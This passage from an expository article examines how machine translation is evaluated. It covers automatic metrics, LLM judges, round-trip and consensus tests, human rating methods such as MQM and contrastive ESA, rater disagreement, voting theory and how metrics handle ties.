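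Tian and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between annotators, but they calculated these from total scores, so the figures need not contradict the low agreement in other studies. For each pair of annotators, they took the texts both had scored, added up each annotator's scores for each of the ten systems, and compared the two lists of totals. Disagreements about individual sentences partly cancel out in the totals, and annotators can easily put ten systems of very different quality in roughly the same order.

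The researchers also removed some of the disagreement. They sent a text back for re-annotation if two annotators' scores for its ten translations had a correlation below 0.7. This happened to 22.2% of the texts, and they discarded those on which annotators still could not agree. MENT is therefore a good test of whether a metric matches people's judgments where they agree, but it can't show how a metric scores translations of a poem on which careful readers disagree.

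The results for metrics that use references also need some caution. For most texts, Gemini 3.0 Pro produced five translations, and annotators chose one and edited it if necessary. They edited only 29% of the references, so the references may resemble the output of the systems they help to score, particularly Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Systems tuned to the metric

Developers can train a translation system to score well on a metric, or have it generate many translations and keep the one with the best score. Some of the gain in score will come from better translations and the rest from wording that the metric overrates, but the same metric can't be used to separate the two.

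Lavie et al. measured the effect by repeating their 2025 analysis without the systems that were likely to have used metrics in this way. Agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25 without a reference, and from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22. It barely changed for GPT-4.1, which went from 0.849 to 0.840, or for chrF, probably because few developers optimise for chrF. Removing systems also changed the mix being ranked, which could itself affect agreement, but the metrics that developers most often target improved the most. Lavie et al. advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

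This problem can also affect LLM judges. Tencent wanted an evaluation method to measure its models' progress and guide their development, and TransRubric is the main measure in its report. On TransRubric, the largest Hy-MT3 model beat every other model that ran without extended reasoning. It also came first with the other judge, which makes the result more convincing.

### Translating back

In a round-trip test, a model translates a text into another language and back, and an evaluator compares the result with the original. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) took each of 200 English texts through eight sequences of languages, for 1,600 tests. An LLM judge marked errors by comparing the two English versions, which required no knowledge of the languages in between.

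Strong open models scored above 88 out of 100 for widely used languages but below 50 for languages with little training data. The test can therefore detect serious loss of meaning in languages where human translators and good judges are hard to find.

Skorobogat and colleagues also compared the results with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, and report a correlation of 0.94. The comparison covers only three models, each with and without extended reasoning. With six items and no ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. LMArena's users judge all kinds of answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about translation.

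A round trip can't show whether the text in the middle sounds natural. The stiff "One can do nothing about that" will probably come back as "Da kann man nichts machen", because it follows the German closely. "It can't be helped" may come back as "Es lässt sich nicht ändern", which has almost the same meaning but different wording. A strict comparison would favour the version that hardly anybody would say. Early systems could even score well by leaving words untranslated and copying them back.

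### Answering questions from the translation

Another indirect test is whether a translation lets people do what the original lets them do. The evaluator writes questions about the source, has a reader or a language model answer them using only the translation, and checks the answers. This is useful for instructions. If a reader of a translated medicine leaflet gets the dose wrong, the translation has failed, even if it is elegant.

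The test covers only what the evaluator thought to ask. A model may also answer from general knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the translation contained the information. Asking the same questions without the translation helps detect this.

Questions about meaning also miss most of the differences that speakers disagree about. A reader asked whether the person on the platform can do anything about the missed train would say no after reading "It can't be helped", "Nothing to be done" or "One can do nothing about that", so all three translations would pass.

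### Agreement with other candidates

An evaluator without a reference can instead compare a translation with other machine translations of the same source. If *n* translations are available, the consensus score of a translation *h* is

score(*h*) = (sum of its similarity to each of the others) / (*n* − 1)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses this idea to choose a system's output, usually by scoring many of the system's own candidate translations against each other. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that this technique, among others, could bias automatic rankings.

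Suppose a model translates "Da kann man nichts machen" ten times. It writes "There is nothing we can do about it" six times, "There's nothing you can do" three times, and "It can't be helped" once. Let the similarity be 1 between identical translations, 0.5 between the first two versions, and 0.1 between either of those and the third.

| Translation | Calculation | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
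| There is nothing we can do about it | (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.1) / 9 | 0.73 |
| There's nothing you can do | (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 0.1) / 9 | 0.57 |
| It can't be helped | (9 × 0.1) / 9 | 0.10 |

"It can't be helped" comes last even if every native speaker prefers it in this situation. If the one odd translation had been "Never mind", the low score would have been right. Scoring by consensus can expose an isolated mistake, but it also penalises a rare good phrase and misses any mistake that most candidates share. A similarity measure that recognises paraphrases would penalise "It can't be helped" less, but the score still wouldn't depend on how natural it sounds.

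Alternative translations can still help when there is no reference. In WMT's 2025 task, a version of COMETpoly that used two alternative translations scored 0.506 on segments, compared with 0.484 for COMETKiwi and 0.539 for COMET-22, which used a human reference. The metrics were also trained on different data, so the alternatives may not account for the whole gain over COMETKiwi.

The UvA-MT metric could have a similar bias towards common phrasing, because it scores a translation by the average probability that a language model, after calibration, assigns to each word or piece of a word. In the same task, it scored 0.464 on segments, below the baseline that uses only the translation.

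### Disagreements that remain behind one score

Without a reference, a judge that finds no error in either "It can't be helped" or "Nothing to be done" can give both full marks, whichever one a translator happened to write. But the equal scores don't show whether native speakers have no preference between the two or disagree about which is more natural.

Deducting points for errors also hides how many native speakers would object to a translation. WMT (2026) converts error marks into scores by deducting 2.5 points from 100 for a minor error, such as awkward phrasing, and 10 for a major one. A judge that finds "It can't be helped" old-fashioned might therefore give it 97.5, and the score would be the same whether one in ten speakers objected or nine in ten.

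Running the judge repeatedly doesn't recover this information. For *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators who were studying English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and TransRubric scored each one ten times. The standard deviation of the ten scores averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for the judge. This compares ten people with ten runs of the same program, although Tencent presents the judge's smaller spread as greater consistency. The annotators' figure includes differences in strictness and taste as well as carelessness, while the judge's only measures how repeatable its scores are.

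The same study compared each rater's preferences with a standard that experts made by revising the annotators' scores and averaging them. TransRubric agreed with this standard on 59.9% of pairs, and the annotators on 54.7% on average. Three of the ten annotators agreed with it more often than TransRubric did. TransRubric was therefore closer to the averaged opinion than most annotators were, but an average can't show which pairs they disagreed on.

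An evaluator can handle some disagreements in the prompt. If told that the readers live in Lisbon, an LLM judge may accept *autocarro* and mark *ônibus* as wrong. COMETKiwi has no input for such an instruction, which is also why it can give high scores to text in the wrong language.

The balance between accuracy and fluency is harder to see. In Kim and colleagues' system, an accuracy error rated 2 carries the same penalty as a fluency error rated 2, although raters weigh the two differently.

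## Collecting human judgments that can be compared

Researchers test metrics and LLM judges against human scores, so a fault in how they collect those scores affects every later comparison. A well-designed evaluation can remove much of the disagreement that arises because some raters are stricter than others or overlook errors. Real differences in preference remain, though the evaluation can hide them.

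### One segment, three methods

Take the German segment "Der letzte Zug ist weg. Da kann man nichts machen" and two translations:

- A: "The last train has gone. One can do nothing about that."
- B: "The train has gone. It can't be helped."

A is complete but stiff. B sounds natural but leaves out "last", so the listener doesn't learn that there are no more trains tonight.

With MQM, the rater marks each error, and fixed weights turn the marks into a penalty. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) used 25 points for gibberish, 5 for any other major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A gets 1 point for its awkward second sentence. If the rater considers the missing "last" a minor error, B also gets 1 point and the two tie. If the rater considers it major, B gets 5 points and A clearly wins. Raters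 who mark the same errors give the same score as long as they also agree on severity.

With ESA, the rater marks the errors and then chooses a score. On the scale in *Contrastive ESA*, 65 to 80 means a translation has minor inaccuracies or awkwardness and needs only light proofreading. Both translations fit that description if the omission is minor. A rater who prefers B might score B at 80 and A at 70, which records a preference that MQM would have shown as a tie. Another rater with the same preference might score B at 75 and A at 65.

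If asked to choose between the two, both raters would pick B, and it would no longer matter that they use the scale differently. But the choice alone doesn't show why they preferred B. Song and colleagues' raters could also say that one translation was much better or that the two were about the same.

| Method | Disagreement it reduces | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | how much each type of error should cost | which errors raters notice and how severe they are |
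| ESA | which category an error belongs to | what a score of 70 means |
| MQM or ESA with translations side by side | errors marked in one translation but missed in another | whether something is an error at all |
| choice between two | strictness and use of the scale | how much fidelity matters compared with naturalness |

### Two translations side by side

Song and colleagues compared three methods on news translations from WMT's 2023 task: MQM with one translation at a time, MQM with two translations side by side, and a simple choice between two. The same three professional translators judged each item with every method, so differences between the methods can't come from different people. The researchers worked out whether each translator's judgments favoured one system, the other or neither on each segment, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha from these preferences.

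| Systems compared | Separate MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all five pairs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Chinese–English, top two systems | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| English–German, all five pairs | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| English–German, top two systems | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Agreement was low with every method. Showing annotators the translations together improved agreement more for the two systems a metric ranked highest than for all pairs combined. It also helped more with short texts. In the shortest third of the Chinese–English segments, side-by-side MQM raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.32, but in the longest third alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.17.

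The effect on consistency was much larger. If two translations contain the same awkward phrase, a rater should mark it in both or in neither. Song and colleagues counted how often a rater who marked an error in wording shared by both translations had marked the same words in the other one. For Chinese–English, the share rose from 26.8% with separate MQM to 67.5% side by side, and for English–German from 45.1% to 78.7%.

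Consistency also improved by 18 to 20 percentage points for systems that raters had not seen next to each other. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' general idea of what counts as an error. Practice may also have helped, because the translators did the separate MQM in 2023 and the other two tasks in 2024.

Alpha rose far less than consistency because the two measure different things. Suppose one rater objects to a phrase that appears in both translations and another rater doesn't. If the first rater marks it in only one translation, the other system gets an undeserved advantage. Marking it in both removes that advantage, but the two raters still disagree about the phrase. Marking shared phrases in both translations also increased ties from 7% to 17% of Chinese–English comparisons and from 7% to 12% of English–German ones.

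Song and colleagues estimate that simple choice costs about a third less than MQM. They warn that its coarse scale can miss subtle differences, and it produced the most ties. But for two pairs of Chinese–English systems, simple choice showed a clear difference (p < 0.001) where separate MQM showed no clear difference (p = 0.28 and 0.21). Raters may have had a preference they could not express as errors.

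### Three translations on one screen

*Contrastive ESA* had professional translators score English–Japanese translations with one to four versions on the screen at a time. The 97 segments came from WMT's 2025 test, with translations by nine systems and one human. Two of the translations appeared twice, to show how consistently raters scored the same text.

| Translations shown together | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters | Average gap when one rater repeats | Errors marked per segment |
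|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three translations together gave the shortest time and the smallest gap between raters. Most of the time saved was on news, where the average fell from 81 to 43 seconds, and on speech, where it fell from 100 to 71. Social media posts took about 55 seconds either way. Raters also marked fewer errors when they saw three translations. They may have realised by comparing versions that some suspected errors were acceptable, or they may have read each version less closely.

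The gap for a single rater did not shrink, since 9.7 and 10.5 are within each other's margin of error. If the gaps for a single rater and the gaps between raters are distributed in roughly the same way, variance is proportional to the square of the gap. Slips then explain 9.7² / 20.0², or 24%, of the variance between raters when they see one translation, and 10.5² / 17.0², or 38%, when they see three. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between raters, such as strictness or taste. The true share of slips may be higher, because raters scored the repeated translations within the same document and could go back to change earlier scores.

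The smaller gap between raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come partly from all the scores moving closer together. With one translation on the screen, the systems' average scores ranged from 58.0 to 80.4, a spread of 22.4 points. With three, they ranged from 64.5 to 83.2, a spread of 18.7. The spread fell by 17%, and the gap between raters fell by 15%. *Contrastive ESA* also measured how well random subsets of the data reproduced the full ranking, and found only a slight improvement, from a Kendall's tau of 0.802 to 0.813.

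Showing translations together can create new biases. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. This effect is small compared with most differences between systems, and showing random combinations spreads it fairly evenly. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four. Its lead over the next system was at most about three points, but the change shows that the method can affect where a human translation ranks.

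### Choosing the best and the worst

In best–worst scaling, a rater sees several translations and picks only the best and the worst. With four translations, these two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons. The best is better than the other three, and the worst is worse than the two in the middle, so only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared best–worst scaling with MQM on literary paragraphs in four language pairs, using verified human translations and output from nine systems. With MQM, student raters judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than machine ones. With best–worst scaling, raters identified the human translations 80–100% of the time. More experienced raters did better, so the choice of method may not explain the whole gap.

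MQM has a weakness with literature, because a flat translation with no errors gets a perfect score and beats a lively one that loses a point for one odd word. Kocmi mentions this as a possible reason why literary texts got the highest scores in WMT's 2025 evaluation, where the best English–Japanese system averaged 98.4 out of 100 on them. Another possible reason is that the organisers selected especially difficult texts for news, speech and social media, but not for literature.

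The comparison by Zhang and colleagues treats the human translation as the right answer, so a rater who prefers a machine translation counts as mistaken. That was probably reasonable for most of the texts they used. It would be harder to defend for Ferstler and colleagues' newer translations, where both readers of one novel consistently preferred the machine's version. A method that always picked the human translation of that novel would fail to reflect those readers' preferences.

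### Why the same people should judge every system

Side-by-side judging ensures that the same person scores both translations. When raters see one translation at a time, the evaluator has to assign both translations to the same rater. Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater both score system A four points higher than system B, but the strict rater gives every translation 12 points less than the lenient one does. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B will appear to be eight points better.

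| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| average from the lenient rater | 84 | 80 |
| average from the strict rater | 72 | 68 |
| strict rater scores 70% of A's segments and 30% of B's | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| strict rater scores the same half of the segments for both | 78.0 | 74.0 |

In the third row, B has the higher average although both raters think A is better. Adding more segments won't fix this if the strict rater keeps scoring most of A's translations. In the last row, the strict rater lowers both averages equally, so the four-point difference is correct.

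An evaluator could try to correct the third row by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. This puts A ahead again, but by only 3.4 points. The strict rater scored more of the better system's translations, which raised that rater's average, so the correction removes part of A's real lead. Standardising scores works best when every rater has seen a similar mix of systems.

Song and colleagues therefore had the same three translators judge every system's translation of a document. They took this arrangement from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a 2024 paper by Riley and colleagues about designing evaluations that give the same ranking when repeated. It is better to use different groups of raters for different documents. If the same three people judged the whole test, the comparison would be fair, but the result would depend on their taste.

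The same principle applies when researchers compare types of text. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) describes 18,800 ESA annotations covering news and two technical fields. Within each language pair, the same annotators judged the same six systems in all three fields. If separate groups had judged the news and technical texts, a difference in scores could have come from differences between the groups.

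### How a ranking can be stable when single judgments are not

When ten annotators scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, their scores had a standard deviation of about 15.6 points. Suppose that two systems differ in quality by three points and that each score varies randomly with this standard deviation. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 15.6 × √2, or about 22 points, so the better system would score higher on a single segment only about 55% of the time.

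Averaging scores over 100 segments reduces the standard error of the difference to 2.2 points, and the better system comes out ahead about 91% of the time. With 400 segments, the standard error is 1.1 points and the better system comes out ahead 99.7% of the time. A ranking can therefore be very stable even if two raters would agree on individual segments only slightly more often than chance.

Song and colleagues' results show this pattern. Any two of their three methods agreed on 54–65% of segment comparisons, yet all three put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. In the remaining pair, simple choice favoured a different system from the two MQM methods, but its result was well within chance (p = 0.26). The four versions of contrastive ESA also agreed on which two systems were best and which two were worst, although the top two sometimes swapped places.

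Averaging ratings doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as one for literal translations. Song and colleagues used the same raters for all three methods, so their stable rankings don't show that other raters would have produced the same order. To test that, an evaluator has to repeat the evaluation with new raters.

A stable ranking is also of little help in judging any particular translation. The average is enough for choosing a system to translate a large volume of text, but not for deciding whether to print "It can't be helped" in a novel, because it doesn't show how readers would react to that sentence.

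### WMT's evaluation in 2025

WMT divided its 2025 evaluation into tasks of about an hour, each with output from several systems. Every segment got two annotations. For most language pairs, all raters also completed the same control task, so the organisers could measure how strict and consistent each rater was. Kocmi reports the average correlation between raters on these control tasks.

| English into | Raters | Seconds per segment | Correlation between raters |
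|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40.3 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 96.8 | 0.85 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89.2 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96.2 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 56.9 | 0.17 |

Agreement between raters depends partly on how much the translations differ in quality, so the Arabic raters' higher agreement doesn't show that they were better or more careful than the Japanese raters. The Japanese and Chinese raters were experienced professional translators or linguists, and neither how fast raters worked nor how many errors they marked predicted agreement. Many of the Egyptian Arabic translations were very bad, so raters could reach a high correlation just by separating those from the rest. Japanese raters marked only about one minor error per segment and one major error in every five segments, so most of their disagreements were about fairly good translations.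 In Maasai, even the best system averaged only 11.5 out of 100, so there was little difference in quality for raters to agree on.

The ranking grouped together systems that a statistical test could not reliably separate. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14. Automatic scores had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

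Automatic scores still influenced the result, because the organisers used them to choose about 18 systems per language pair for people to judge. Human raters might never have seen translations from a system whose style the metrics undervalued.

### What changed in 2026

For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones. It also adopted contrastive ESA. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

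Organisers can allocate judgments dynamically, deciding during the evaluation which systems need more. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this.

1. Raters judge every system on a small number of segments.
2. A program ranks the systems on the scores so far.
3. It picks the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the system's rank, so the leader is twice as likely to come up as the runner-up.
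4. A rater judges that system on a new segment, the program updates the ranking, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

Dividing 1,000 judgments equally among ten systems gives each system 100. If the ranking stayed the same throughout and we ignore the first step, this method would instead give about 341 to the leader, 171 to the runner-up and 34 to the system in last place. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the top two systems falls from 2.8 to 1.9 points, while between the bottom two it rises from 2.8 to 4.7. The method therefore suits someone who wants to find the best system, but not a developer whose system is near the bottom.

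The method also makes scores harder to compare, because raters judge the top systems on segments that they don't judge for the others. If those segments are harder, the leaders' averages fall unfairly. To correct for this, Zouhar and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and random noise. They estimate quality and difficulty from the existing scores, predict the missing ones, and compare all systems on the full set. A strict rater who joins late could cause a similar bias by scoring mostly leading systems. The model has no term for strictness, so an evaluator would have to add one or otherwise balance the raters.

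### When higher agreement is a gain

Higher agreement is clearly a gain when it comes from raters correcting oversights. A rater can see the same phrase in two translations and mark it in both, or notice a missing "last" because the other translation includes it, without adopting anyone else's opinion.

Clearer instructions can also help. In a smaller experiment that still showed raters one translation at a time, *Contrastive ESA* compared standard ESA with its own version, which had more detailed instructions, a tutorial and a scale in steps of five with a description for each range. The average gap between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Raters also marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, and took slightly longer, so they didn't agree more just because they overlooked more. The descriptions give raters a shared idea of what a score of 70 means without telling them which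 translation to prefer.

Instructions can go further and settle a question that speakers disagree about. An evaluator might tell raters to give at least 85 to any translation that keeps the full meaning, however stiff. Raters would then agree much more on a score for "One can do nothing about that", but the agreement would come from the rule, and the scores would no longer show that hardly anyone would say the sentence.

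Sometimes an evaluation needs such a rule. WMT gave the 2026 systems instructions with each text, for example to write formally or to keep a user's internet slang, and announced that ignoring them would count as an error. An English source often leaves the level of formality open, so raters without the instructions would have to guess. When raters who have them agree that an informal translation is wrong, their judgment is correct, but only for readers who asked for formal language.

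Evaluators can also raise agreement by leaving people out. Song and colleagues excluded one Chinese–English translator whose error count was more than two standard deviations above the average in side-by-side MQM, which left 220 of the 377 segments. They also published the consistency results with that translator included, and these were almost the same. This check matters because a translator who marks many errors may be careless or may have higher standards, and excluding them raises agreement either way.

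To help see how new instructions have changed raters' judgments, an evaluator can ask a separate group of native speakers which of two translations they would rather read, without giving them any scoring rules. If nearly all the raters following the instructions favour one translation but the separate group splits evenly, the instructions have produced agreement that those readers don't share.

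## Turning divided votes into a score

Suppose 60 of 100 native speakers prefer "There is nothing we can do about it" and 40 prefer "It can't be helped". Most evaluations would record a win for the first translation and ignore the 40 votes for the second. Whether this loses useful information depends on what the votes measure.

### Two readings of a 60:40 split

The raters may have been looking for a correct answer. Perhaps one translation contains a mistake that is easy to miss, and each rater notices it with probability 0.6. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is then more reliable than a single voter. With five independent raters, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

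10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The votes may instead be preferences, with 60% of speakers liking one translation better and 40% the other. The same sum then gives the chance that the majority in a sample of five matches the majority of all speakers.

| Raters | Chance that the majority picks the 60% option | Standard error of the measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 22 points |
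| 25 | 85% | 10 points |
| 101 | 98% | 5 points |
| 1,001 | practically 100% | 1.5 points |

Suppose 60% of a thousand raters vote for the first translation. If there is a correct answer, the majority has almost certainly picked it, and the other 40% were wrong. If the votes are preferences, they show that between 57% and 63% of speakers prefer the first translation. Those who prefer the other one aren't mistaken, and adding raters doesn't make them a smaller share of speakers.

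Condorcet's theorem applies only to decisions that can be factually right or wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls "correctness-apt". Such decisions include whether a translation leaves out the word "last", but probably not which of two accurate translations sounds better.

Even for questions of fact, raters who never speak to each other may not be independent, because the same things can mislead them all. Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of segments and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%, where a faulty source text suggests the wrong translation. On average, a rater is right 60% of the time and a majority of five 68%. But as the number of raters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, because a large group will almost always get the misleading segments wrong.

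### Majorities that go in a circle

With three translations, majority preferences may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose readers fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is nothing we can do about it | It can't be helped | Nothing to be done |
| 2 | It can't be helped | Nothing to be done | There is nothing we can do about it |
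| 3 | Nothing to be done | There is nothing we can do about it | It can't be helped |

Two-thirds of readers prefer "There is nothing we can do about it" to "It can't be helped". Two-thirds prefer "It can't be helped" to "Nothing to be done", and two-thirds prefer "Nothing to be done" to "There is nothing we can do about it". Each reader ranks the three translations consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. As Schwartz explains in *Cycles and Social Choice*, any choice is then unstable, because some majority prefers another option.

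No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If the first translation scores higher than the second and the second higher than the third, the first must also score higher than the third. Averaging the ranks gives all three translations the same score, which hides the clear winner in each comparison. No voting rule fully solves the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls "startling".

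Cycles occur in translation data. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, examined 25 sets of human rankings from WMT's 2010 and 2011 evaluations and found only nine without a cycle. Eight of those nine compared eight or fewer systems, and two of those eight compared only two systems, which cannot form a cycle.

The worst case was French–English in 2010, with 24 systems. Lopez searched for the ranking that contradicted majority votes by the smallest total margin. Even that ranking contradicted 24 majorities, whose margins added up to 61 votes, and Lopez concluded there was no sensible way to order the systems. But none of those margins was larger than six votes, and 11 were only one vote. Raters also compared different pairs of systems on different sentences. Many of the cycles may therefore come from small samples rather than from raters with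 circular preferences.

Checking individual items for cycles requires several people to rank the same outputs. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *TASTE* for graphic designs made by image generators. For each of nine criteria, five professional designers ranked four images for each of 80 prompts. The majorities formed a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% expected from random rankings.

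Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not divide into factions. The low rate of cycles is good evidence against random ranking, but it doesn't rule out factions. If five designers split into two factions, and everyone in a faction ranks the images the same way, the larger faction wins every comparison, so no cycle can form.

### How well anyone can predict one vote

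If speakers disagree, no metric can predict every vote. Agreement between raters limits how well even the best possible metric can do.

Let *m* be the share of speakers who prefer the more popular of two translations. The best guess about a randomly chosen speaker is that they prefer the popular one, and this guess is right with probability *m*. Two randomly chosen speakers agree if both prefer the popular translation or both prefer the other, which has probability

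*a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

Solving for *m* gives *m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

An evaluator usually knows only the average agreement *A* over many items. The average accuracy of the best predictor, *P*, then lies within these limits:

*A* ≤ *P* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because 1 − *m* is never larger than *m*, so (1 − *m*)² is at most *m*(1 − *m*). Therefore *a* is at most *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*) = *m*. The upper limit holds because the square-root curve bends downwards, so the average of several square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

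Readers of the novels agreed with each other 63.7% of the time, so the best predictor would match between 64% and 76% of individual votes. The figure would be 76% if every passage divided readers 76 to 24, and 64% if readers were unanimous on 27% of passages and evenly split on the rest. Distinguishing these cases takes at least four raters per passage, because with two or three, the chance that they all agree depends only on *A*.

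The calculation assumes that raters are drawn independently from one population, that they can't declare a tie, and that the predictor has no information about who is voting. A predictor given a reader's region or past choices could do better. The novels fit these assumptions only roughly, since the same two people judged every passage of a novel. The 63.7% also comes from just 15 pairs of readers, and if the true agreement were 58%, the limits would be 58% and 70%.

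Small panels can make the ceiling look too high. Zhu and colleagues' designers were unanimous in 17.3% of comparisons, split 4–1 in 36.1% and split 3–2 in 46.6%. The researchers give the average size of the majority as the ceiling for a single rater:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

But each designer's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would get 0.688 by the same calculation. The vote counts also imply that two designers agreed 57.6% of the time, so nobody could expect to predict a new designer's choices correctly more than 69.5% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a related bias in emotion labels, which arises when researchers estimate uncertainty from only a few annotations per item.

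### Metrics that agree with people more than people do

A metric can match human votes more often than another human does without being a better judge of translation. For the novels, a second reader matches the first on 64% of passages. A metric that always picked the more popular version could match the first reader on up to 76%. Its match rate would be higher than the second reader's only because its choices were more typical.

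This matters for claims that metrics now judge translations as well as people do. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used seven WMT test sets that several groups of people had rated. They treated one group's MQM scores as correct and tested the other groups and the metrics against those scores. No rater could belong to two groups, because raters agreeing with their own scores would have inflated the human results. The table shows the percentage of translation pairs that each group or metric put in the same order as the reference group, counting ties.

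| Test set | Best human group | Leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Human raters led in both 2020 sets and one 2022 set, and metrics led in the other four. The only human comparison in 2024 used ESA, so those raters also followed a different method from the group they had to match. Because these percentages include ties, the limits for single votes don't apply directly to them.

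Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics have reached human parity. The 2023 English–German set had only 145 segments with enough ratings, and some of its raters may have done poor work. The tests may also be too easy. On the English–Spanish data, a metric given only the translation ranked systems about as well as the ESA raters did, which suggests that the translations differed mostly in small points of fluency.

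They also ask whether a metric ranks high because it evaluates translations better or only because it matches the style of the raters whose scores count as correct. They cite a metric that agreed exceptionally closely with the raters because its developers had explicitly trained it to match them. A group of people with different taste would look less accurate than the metric when tested against the same raters.

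When a question has a correct answer, researchers can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than people, even if the researchers don't know the answer themselves. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) starts from the fact that two raters who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability *p*, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then their agreement rate *A* is at least *p*². So *p* can't exceed √*A*, which is about 80% when raters agree 63.7% of the time. Under a further assumption about the model's errors, its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority label. A model that matched the majority well over 80% of the time would then be more accurate than the average rater.

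The argument fails if the votes are preferences, because a reader in the minority isn't wrong. Xu and colleagues applied the argument to tasks including natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* notes that even there, earlier research had found that some of the disagreement is intrinsic to the task.

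### Keeping the shares

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to record the share of raters who chose each translation and ask the metric to predict it. One way to score the prediction is the squared error on each vote, where a vote for the first translation counts as 1 and a vote for the second as 0. For a 60:40 split, the average errors are:

- predicting 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
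- predicting 50%: 0.25
- predicting 100%: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

A metric that assigns all its probability to the majority choice scores worse than one that assigns equal probability to each translation. Under majority scoring, the first metric would have received a perfect score.

Measuring the share of speakers who prefer one translation over another takes more raters than most evaluations have. If the true share is 60%, a panel of five will split 3–2 for that translation only about a third of the time, and most of the panel will prefer the other one almost as often. Shares from such small panels are still useful when averaged over many segments, but they are unreliable for any single segment.

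### Ties between good translations

Ties are common when translations are good. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that people's MQM scores were equal for 42% to 53% of translation pairs in WMT's 2022 data, depending on the language pair. In 29% to 40% of all translation pairs, the scores were equal because neither translation had a marked error. Metrics that predict a decimal number hardly ever produce a tie. COMET-22 produced ties for at most 1.3% of translation pairs, while an LLM judge based on GPT-4 produced them for 47% to 70%.

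Many older tests gave metrics no credit for recognising ties. Suppose raters give six translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and swaps only the last two translations. The second gets nine right because it gives the four perfect translations different scores. But several versions of Kendall's tau that WMT used ignored pairs that raters had tied, so they gave the second metric a perfect 1 and the first only 0.78.

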